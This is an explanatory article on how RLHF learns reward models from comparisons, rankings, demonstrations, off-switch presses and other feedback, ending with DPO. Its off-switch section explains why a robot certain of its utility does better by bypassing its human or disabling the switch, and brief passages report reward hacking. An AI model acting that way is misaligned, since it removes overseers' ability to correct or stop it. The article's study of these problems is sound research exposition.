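# Learning rewards from different types of feedback in RLHF

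## Rewards, oracles and the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each of the system's actions, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In RLHF, developers estimate the reward function from people's reactions to the system's behaviour.

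Hand-written rewards go wrong often enough to justify learning a reward from human feedback instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where this happened, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor perform. For example, Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

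Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, and the 2017 work scaled it up to deep neural networks. OpenAI then used the method to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*), and later to train ChatGPT. Today it is one of several training stages, alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and a newer form of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

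### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule by which a system acts. Lambert's example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy is to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a segment is a short stretch of one. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment is its return:

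R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a ten-step segment in which the room stays in range for seven steps has a return of 7. The policy's actions and the states that follow are partly random, so training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces.

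The thermostat's designer wrote the reward, so nobody has to guess it. In RLHF the learner has no written reward, only feedback from an oracle. The oracle is usually a person, though *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) also allows "a scoring model". The oracle's utility represents its preferences as a number for each behaviour. The learner never sees these numbers, and the assumption that they exist is debatable. Kaufmann and colleagues point to psychological research in which people construct their preferences while answering, so the way of asking can shape the answer.

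For language models, the problem is usually treated as a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the answer earns one reward, which is also its return. Discounting is therefore unnecessary, and in the standard set-up the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. One can also describe the same process token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward then arrives only at the end. Treating the answer as one step affects learning because the reward model gives a single number for several paragraphs of text, whereas in a game or a robot task it can spread credit over individual steps.

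For example, a model might give one of three answers to a question. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but hard to follow, and C is fluent but wrong. The oracle's utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has an expected return of 1, and a policy that always gives A has an expected return of 2. The learner can't see these utilities, so it has to infer them from the oracle's feedback.

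### The training loop

RLHF runs through four steps, often more than once.

1. The current policy produces behaviour, such as stretches of play in a game or answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The developers turn some of that behaviour into queries (a pair of answers, say), and the oracle responds to each with a label (the first is better).
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model is a trained function that estimates the utility of any behaviour, including behaviour the oracle has never seen.
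4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model.

RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone could sit through and score. Christiano and colleagues asked for human feedback on less than 1% of their systems' interactions. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. Collecting comparisons, training the reward model and training the policy all happened in parallel, so new comparisons kept arriving as the policy changed. This improved the results and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, because the contractors soon saw the policy's new behavior.

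Ouyang and colleagues first had 40 contractors write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the resulting model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the answers of the smallest model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

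A language model enters the last step with a great deal of ability already, and training can destroy it. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The policy π maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy before this stage, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (Most authors write this weight as β, a letter that also stands for the oracle's reliability, hence the λ.) Chi and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales so that the total is 1.

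Suppose the reward model has learned the correct values for answers A, B and C, which are 2, 1 and 0, and the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, and expected utility rises from 1 to 1.58. With λ = 10, the policy changes very little, giving A 37% of the time, B 33% and C 30%.

### From feedback to a reward function

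Fitting a reward model means inferring the rewards that would explain the oracle's feedback. The inference relies on the likelihood, the probability of the observed feedback if a given reward function were the true one. Computing the likelihood requires a rule for how rewards lead to feedback. For a choice between two answers, the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, under which an oracle picks the answer whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time.

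Suppose the oracle compares A with B four times, perhaps as four different labelers, and picks A three times and B once. Three possibilities are that A is better by 1, that the two are equal, and that B is better by 1. If A is better by 1, the probability of the four labels is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.105. The same method gives the probability of the labels in the other two cases.

| Candidate | Chance of picking A | Likelihood of the four labels | Posterior, all candidates equal beforehand | Posterior, tie favoured beforehand |
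|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 1 | 0.73 | 0.105 | 58% | 34% |
| A and B equal | 0.50 | 0.063 | 34% | 61% |
| B better by 1 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 8% | 5% |

Maximum likelihood picks the candidate with the highest number in the third column, which is A being better by 1. Bayesian updating instead assigns a probability to all three candidates. It starts from a prior, the probability of each candidate before the feedback comes in, multiplies each prior by the likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior. With equal priors, A being better by 1 has the highest posterior, at 58%. With a prior of 60% on a tie and 20% on each of the others, a tie is still the most probable after these four labels, but forty labels in the same proportion would put 98% on A being better.

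A real reward model is a neural network with far too many possible settings to list in a table. Training instead adjusts the network step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. The standard loss here is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is 2.25, 2.77 and 4.24 for the three candidates above. The candidate with the highest likelihood has the lowest loss, so both methods choose the same candidate.

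Most RLHF systems train the policy on that winning candidate as though it were certain to be right. Chi and colleagues call ignoring uncertainty about the reward a major caveat of the standard approach. The table helps show why, since even with equal priors, four labels left a 42% chance that the winning candidate was wrong. The rule behind the likelihood is also a guess. Christiano and colleagues had to amend theirs by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

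### Evidence about utility

The policy trains on an estimate of the utility inferred from feedback. Suppose the labelers were in a hurry and liked C's confident tone, so the reward model scores C at 3 but scores the other two responses correctly. With λ = 1, the policy gives C 67% of the time. The average reward model score rises from 2 to 2.58, while the average utility falls from 1 to 0.58. The developers can see only the reward model score. A heavier penalty would have limited the damage, with utility dropping by about 0.03 at λ = 10, but it would also have limited the gain from a correct reward model to 0.07.

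This is why Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Some of the error is noise. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, even after screening. More labels help with noise, but not with an error that every labeler shares. In one such case from the same survey, an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the labelers' camera angle.

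The learned reward also depends on whose utility the labels reflect. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

Comparisons are the most common kind of feedback for this purpose, but an oracle can react in many other ways. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train reward models on six, and Kaufmann and colleagues list more. Each needs its own account of how utility leads to the feedback, and so its own likelihood. With answers A, B and C, the main types look like this:

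- Comparison: the oracle picks the better of A and B.
- Ranking: the oracle puts all three in order.
- Rating: the oracle scores one answer by itself, for instance 6 out of 10 for B.
- Approval: the oracle marks an answer as good or bad, with no grades between.
- Strength of preference: the oracle indicates how much better A is than B.
- Demonstration: the oracle writes an answer of its own.
- Correction: the oracle edits B into something better.
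- Stop: the oracle interrupts the model halfway through C.
- Written feedback: the oracle comments on B in words, such as "right, but I got lost in the middle".
- Signals from ordinary use: someone copies A into a document, or asks the question again after reading C, with no thought of teaching the model anything.

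## Feedback as a noisy choice among options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives likelihoods for feedback as different as comparisons, demonstrations and presses of an off switch from one assumption, that the oracle chooses among options and tends to pick those that lead to higher utility. Two components then describe each type of feedback. The choice set contains the options the oracle chose among, whether or not anyone displayed them. The grounding maps each option to behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press or a sentence.

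### The choice rule

Write C for the choice set, ψ(c) for the behaviour that option c stands for, and r for the reward function, which here gives the return of a whole trajectory. The probability that the oracle picks c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / [sum over every option c′ in C of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))]

If an option stands for several possible trajectories, their average return replaces r(ψ(c)). The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the oracle picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section.

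Suppose the oracle picks one of the answers A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0, it picks each 33% of the time. At β = 1, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at β = 3 the oracle picks A 95% of the time. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so an oracle with stronger preferences looks the same as a more reliable one. Jeon and colleagues mostly treat β as known, though estimating it is a separate problem.

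The posterior follows by Bayesian updating, as before:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

The sum in the likelihood takes a lot of computation. For a demonstration, it includes a term for every trajectory the person could have shown, so practical systems approximate it.

As β goes to infinity, the probability of picking anything but the best option falls to zero. Each act then becomes a set of inequalities:

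r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

Picking A from the three answers gives r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. A comparison gives one inequality, while a demonstration can give one for every trajectory the person passed over. But a single mistake by the person can permanently rule out the true reward. With a finite β, the mistake only makes the true reward less probable.

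### Where the exponential comes from

Economists and psychologists used this rule long before RLHF. Jeon and colleagues justify it with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. They formalize this by assuming that the oracle's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average.

With ε = 0.42, the average utility of the chosen answer is 1.58. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The oracle might pick A 79% of the time and C 21%, or A 58% and B 42%. Both of these include an extra claim, that the oracle never picks a certain answer, which the shortfall alone doesn't support. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what is known. That means maximising −Σ p(c) log p(c) while holding the average return and the total probability fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

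log p(c) = β × r(ψ(c)) + constant

where β is the multiplier on the average-return constraint. Taking exponentials gives the choice rule. For ε = 0.42 the result is the 67%, 24% and 9% above, with β = 1. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. A shortfall of 1 is what random choice would produce, so β is 0, and anything beyond that makes β negative, meaning that the oracle does worse than chance.

The derivation shows that the exponential assumes the least beyond one known average, but it doesn't show that people's mistakes follow this pattern. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), asked how well the rule fits experimental data, since all the inference depends on it.

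### Options and groundings by type

The table gives Jeon and colleagues' choice set and grounding for each type of feedback. In the last row, the oracle picks the best part of a trajectory.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction by pushing a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
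| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the person's edited version | Itself |
| Off | Switch off, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An equal mix of the trajectories that obey it |
| Proxy reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
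| State of the world | Every state the place could be in | An equal mix of the pasts that end in that state |
| Credit assignment | Every segment of a fixed length | Itself |

In a comparison, the options are known because the learner presents them, whereas learning from a demonstration requires an assumption about what the person's options were. Such implicit choice sets are useful because a person can search over far more trajectories than anyone could display, but the assumed set may be wrong.

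### Switching a robot off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats a press of the off switch as evidence about utility. In the game, a robot can propose an action with utility U and wait. The person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, for a utility of 0. A rational person presses the switch only if U is negative, so a press shows that U is negative. A lightning strike that cut the power would reveal nothing about U, because it doesn't depend on U.

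Jeon and colleagues extend this to trajectories. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, after which the robot stands still until the end.

For example, a robot might be about to cross a rug on its way to a door. Reaching the door is worth 2 and stopping short of the rug is worth 0. The learner doesn't know whether crossing the rug has a reward of 0 or −4, so carrying on has a return of either 2 or −2. With β = 1, a person presses the switch 12% of the time if they don't mind the robot crossing the rug and 88% of the time if they do. If the learner starts from even odds, a press raises the probability that the person minds to 88%. Not pressing lowers it to 12%, as long as the person was watching and could reach the switch. A press doesn't establish that the rug is the problem, though, because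 someone who no longer wanted the robot at the door would also press the switch.

The off-switch game was mainly about whether a robot has a reason to leave its switch working. Suppose the robot thinks U = 2 and U = −2 are equally likely. Acting immediately and switching itself off both have an expected utility of 0. Waiting for a rational person has an expected utility of 1, because the person blocks the action if U = −2. With the 88% reliable person above, this falls to 0.76. But a robot that is certain that U = 2 expects 2 from acting and only 1.76 from waiting for that person, so it does better by bypassing them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, where ignoring the switch would be sensible. They also note that the incentive to wait could disappear if the robot had other ways to learn about U, because it might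 disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

### A hand-written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also giving feedback. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call the written function a proxy reward and infer the true reward from it. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environments they had in mind:

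P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

In their example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot meets lava. A literal reading of her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

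Under inverse reward design, her proxy contains no information about lava. The training environment had no lava, so no proxy could have led the robot into it there. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it therefore give her proxy the same likelihood, and the learner's beliefs about lava stay at the prior. Its beliefs about grass change, because a proxy without a grass penalty would have produced worse behaviour on her training map.

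The robot's planning has to account for this uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 under the posterior, its average reward is 0, and a planner that maximises average reward will treat lava as a harmless shortcut. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them at each step.

The likelihood takes a lot of computation because its denominator includes every possible proxy, and each one requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another infers the reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces in training. A larger β represents more trust in Alice's reward design.

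The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, which are simple maps made of squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. Robots using inverse reward design ran into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The tests used artificial proxies and no human designers. Worst-case planning also makes robots avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in the paper's example.

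In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treat each reward as an observation of one common true reward. They ran user studies with human designers.

### The state of a room

A room that people have lived in also contains evidence of what they want. In an example from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. The robot never saw Alice act, but it can see that the vase is intact. The likelihood adds up every past that could have led to the room as it is:

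P(state | r) = sum of P(trajectory | r) over every past trajectory ending in that state

Suppose Alice had to cross the room once, and walking straight across would have broken the vase but saved effort worth 1 compared with going round. At β = 1, she has a 27% chance of going round if she doesn't mind broken vases, and an 88% chance if a broken vase lowers her reward by 3. An observer who starts with even odds on these two cases and then sees the vase intact would put the probability that she minds at 77%.

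If the vase had stood in a far corner, it would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, and the robot would have learned nothing. Shah and colleagues found this failure in their tests, where the robot broke the vase when it was far from Alice's route but on the robot's.

The method worked in their other test environments. In one, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and then harvested apples. In another, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The robot correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked having batteries, since both explanations fit what it saw. Shah and colleagues had to supply the relevant features by hand and tell the robot exactly how the environment worked.

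Summing over all pasts is feasible only in tiny environments. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trained models to simulate backwards from the observed state, and learned the features automatically. In tests on simulated robots, this method earned an average reward of 4,591 from one snapshot of a running "cheetah", compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward. A simpler method that just rewarded resemblance to the snapshot earned 6,466. With ten snapshots, simulating the past earned more than the simpler method, 6,917 compared with 6,245. Results varied widely between runs, so the cheetah task gives little evidence that simulating the past helped. The evidence is stronger in gridworlds, where it solved several environments in which the simpler method failed.

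Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem that better simulation alone won't solve. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, in which case its state is weak evidence of how clean he wants it.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The same choice can support different conclusions depending on the alternatives. Suppose a labeler writes answer B, which is correct but hard to follow, and the learner is considering two reward functions. One gives answers A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0. The other rewards difficult prose and gives them 1, 2 and 0. If the learner assumes the labeler could have written any of the three, seeing B raises the probability that the labeler prefers difficult prose from 50% to 73%. But if the labeler couldn't have written anything as clear as A, the choice was only between B and C, and the probability should rise only to 55%.

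*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

If the person does something outside the assumed choice set, the learner can detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied cases that are harder to detect, where the feedback falls within the assumed set. They simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds with lava and a goal, generating 24 cases for each kind of error. They measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot given the true choice set, so a negative loss means that the mistake helped.

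| Assumed set | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest being 24.7. In one of these cases, the person could choose between only two paths, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's assumed set included that path and several better ones, but not the worse path the person had rejected. The chosen path therefore looked like the worst option available, and the learner inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths.

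The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the true and assumed sets turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that losses average to zero if each error is as likely as its mirror image and the person would give the same feedback from either set. Real errors may not be balanced this way. *I Know What You Meant* criticises the assumption that every user can give a robot any demonstration. This assumption biases the errors towards assumed sets that are too large.

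Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the disastrous cases less likely. Their results limit this advice, because a large set was harmless only when the best option was open to the person. The shopper, for example, could not choose a pack they hadn't noticed. In another of their gridworlds, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal and overlooked a better path that avoided the lava. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected that path, and lost 0.666. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite and proves that underestimating the person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them.

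A person's preferences can also affect which options they see. An online shop recommends products that it expects a customer to like, so the customer chooses from a set that already reflects their taste. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows that ignoring this can bias the estimated preferences, and finds the problem in widely used datasets.

### A relabelling or a recipe

The paper's reviewers mainly objected that Jeon and colleagues had put known methods into new notation. One wrote that the best formalisms work like a periodic table, where the layout exposes a missing entry, and that this one "does not reveal a new method". Another asked what researchers could now do or think about that they couldn't before, and suspected that the methods had stayed separate because each type of feedback may need its own efficient representation.

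Jeon and colleagues answer that the formalism provides a recipe for new types of feedback. Their hypothetical example is credit assignment, the last row of the earlier table. Once someone specifies that the options are all segments of a given length and that each segment stands for itself, the choice rule gives the likelihood. The formalism also led them to treat a person's choice of feedback type as evidence about the reward. After Jeon and colleagues responded with new experiments and analyses, the first of these reviewers recommended acceptance. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) concluded that the framework helps compare existing methods and that the idea about choosing between types was new and useful.

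Whoever applies the recipe still has to make the hardest decisions, which are what the person could have done and what each option stands for. The gridworld results show how harmful a wrong choice set can be. The efficiency objection also still applies because of the sums over all trajectories and all proxies.

Jeon and colleagues had to adapt several types of feedback to fit this framework. Earlier work on the off switch covered only a single action, so they defined what stopping means partway through a trajectory. They replaced the literal reading of reward and punishment with a comparison against what the person expected. They treated an improved trajectory as the winner of a comparison, where earlier work had treated it as a demonstration.

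Jeon and colleagues had to change the mathematics to treat the state of the world as a choice. Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of the possible pasts, whereas Jeon and colleagues average the returns of those pasts and put the average into the exponential. Suppose Alice could also have spared the vase by taking an absurd detour with a return of −10. Under Shah and colleagues' likelihood, the probability that she cares about the vase stays at 77%, because she would almost never have taken the detour. Under Jeon and colleagues' likelihood, the detour counts as much as the sensible route around the vase, and the probability rises to 95%. The original likelihood seems more reasonable here, since a route that Alice would never take shouldn't affect what the robot concludes about her.

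## Comparisons and rankings

A comparison is a choice from a set of two. With β absorbed into the rewards, the choice rule depends only on the difference between them:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Statisticians developed the model to rate players from their match results. If answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.88.

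### The loss for one pair

For a single comparison, the negative log-likelihood loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning rewards from comparisons as logistic regression on reward differences. For language models, the reward network is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

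Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The derivative of the loss gives the size of the push on each score, 1 − σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. If the reward model already scores the three answers at 2, 1 and 0, the possible labels have these effects:

| Label | Probability under the model | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
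| A over B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| B over A | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| C over A | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A label changes the reward model a lot if it is surprising, and barely at all if the model already predicts it with confidence. If labelers pick A over B 73% of the time, the updates in the two directions cancel when A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so the gap stays at 1. But if the pair has only one label, there are no opposing updates, and repeated training on it keeps widening the gap. Developers therefore tend to stop training early. *RLBFF* (2025), which compares several kinds of reward model, trains its Bradley-Terry models for a single pass over the data because they overfit after that.

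Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own sample answers averaged 0.

### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The oracle picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the order A, B, C this gives

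P = [e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

and a loss of 0.72. The reverse order has a probability of 2%.

Developers often split rankings into pairs instead, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. The order A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. The product of these three probabilities is 0.47, which is close to 0.49, but multiplying them treats the labels as independent. Three independent comparisons would be circular 13% of the time (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A), but a ranking can't be. Splitting also overstates the amount of evidence, because ranking nine answers takes eight choices but produces 36 pairs.

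To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt when they trained InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. A prompt with nine answers then counted as much as a prompt with four, and the network had to process each answer only once.

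They also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out.

### Ties and "much better"

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties but dropped the ties before training, so the reward model got no evidence that those answers were close. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each clip, and discarded a pair only when the person couldn't compare the clips. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, a tie produces a gradient of size 0.23 on each score, which moves the scores closer together.

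Another option is to give ties their own probability. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each labeler perceives an answer's utility plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the higher total. The model follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. (A bell curve gives the Thurstone model instead.)

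Ties fit into this account if the labeler reports one whenever the perceived difference is small, and stronger labels fit in the same way. Suppose the labeler reports a tie when the perceived difference is below 0.5 in either direction, and "much better" when it is above 2. The labels then have these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

| Pair | First much better | First slightly better | Tie | Second better |
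|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27% | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| A and C | 50% | 32% | 11% | 8% |

A simpler way to use stronger labels is to subtract a margin m inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

With a margin of 2, the label "A is much better than C" pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50 instead of 0.12. For "much better", this loss is exactly the likelihood from the threshold model. For "slightly better", the two differ because the threshold model also treats the label as evidence that the gap is small. It pulls the scores together once the gap exceeds 1.25, while a loss with a small margin always pushes them apart. Both methods assume labelers use the words in the same way, but "much better" has no fixed unit, unlike the amount of money someone would pay for the better answer.

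### Comparing clips of robots and games

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss on video clips, with the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip as its score. This assumes that people judge a clip by its return and not, for example, by its regret. Their allowance for random answers changes the formula to

P(first clip) = 0.9 × σ(difference in score) + 0.05

The amended loss gives every label a probability of at least 5%, which limits the effect of a single mistake. Suppose the model scores the first clip 5 points higher than the second, but the person picks the second. The gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.11 under the amended loss, because a random answer is then the more probable explanation for the label.

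"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels on eight simulated robotics tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient on most tasks. On the simulated "ant" task, however, human labels did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

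"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used about 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari games. The results were similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of synthetic labels, and often comparable to those from 40% fewer. Human labels worked especially well in Enduro, a racing game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so the differences between individual games are weak evidence.

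The experiments also tested whether comparisons lose information that exact scores would provide. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained to predict the true total reward of each clip, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to apply the Bradley-Terry likelihood without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution for the best policy under the drift penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

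r(answer) = λ × log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + λ × log Z

where Z is the factor that rescales the probabilities to a total of 1. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer, but Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(λ × log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − λ × log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

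In the example from the first section, training with λ = 1 changed the probabilities of the three answers from one third each to 67%, 24% and 9%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each lowered by 1.31, so the policy determines the reward function up to an additive constant.

The gradient of the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model's output could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

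The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even while the winner becomes less likely. If training halves the winner's probability and quarters the loser's, the loss falls, and the probability taken from both moves to answers that nobody compared. Length can also distort the result, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses a length-normalised version of the loss to reduce this bias. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to data with ties.

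Later comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning are mixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compared them on six combinations of model and task, and each outperformed the other on three. DPO did better when labels were scarce.

### Comparison data in 2025 and 2026

Pairwise comparisons remain common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes this to their simplicity and their natural fit with choice models. But in several recent reports on how developers trained their models, another model now does much of the comparing.

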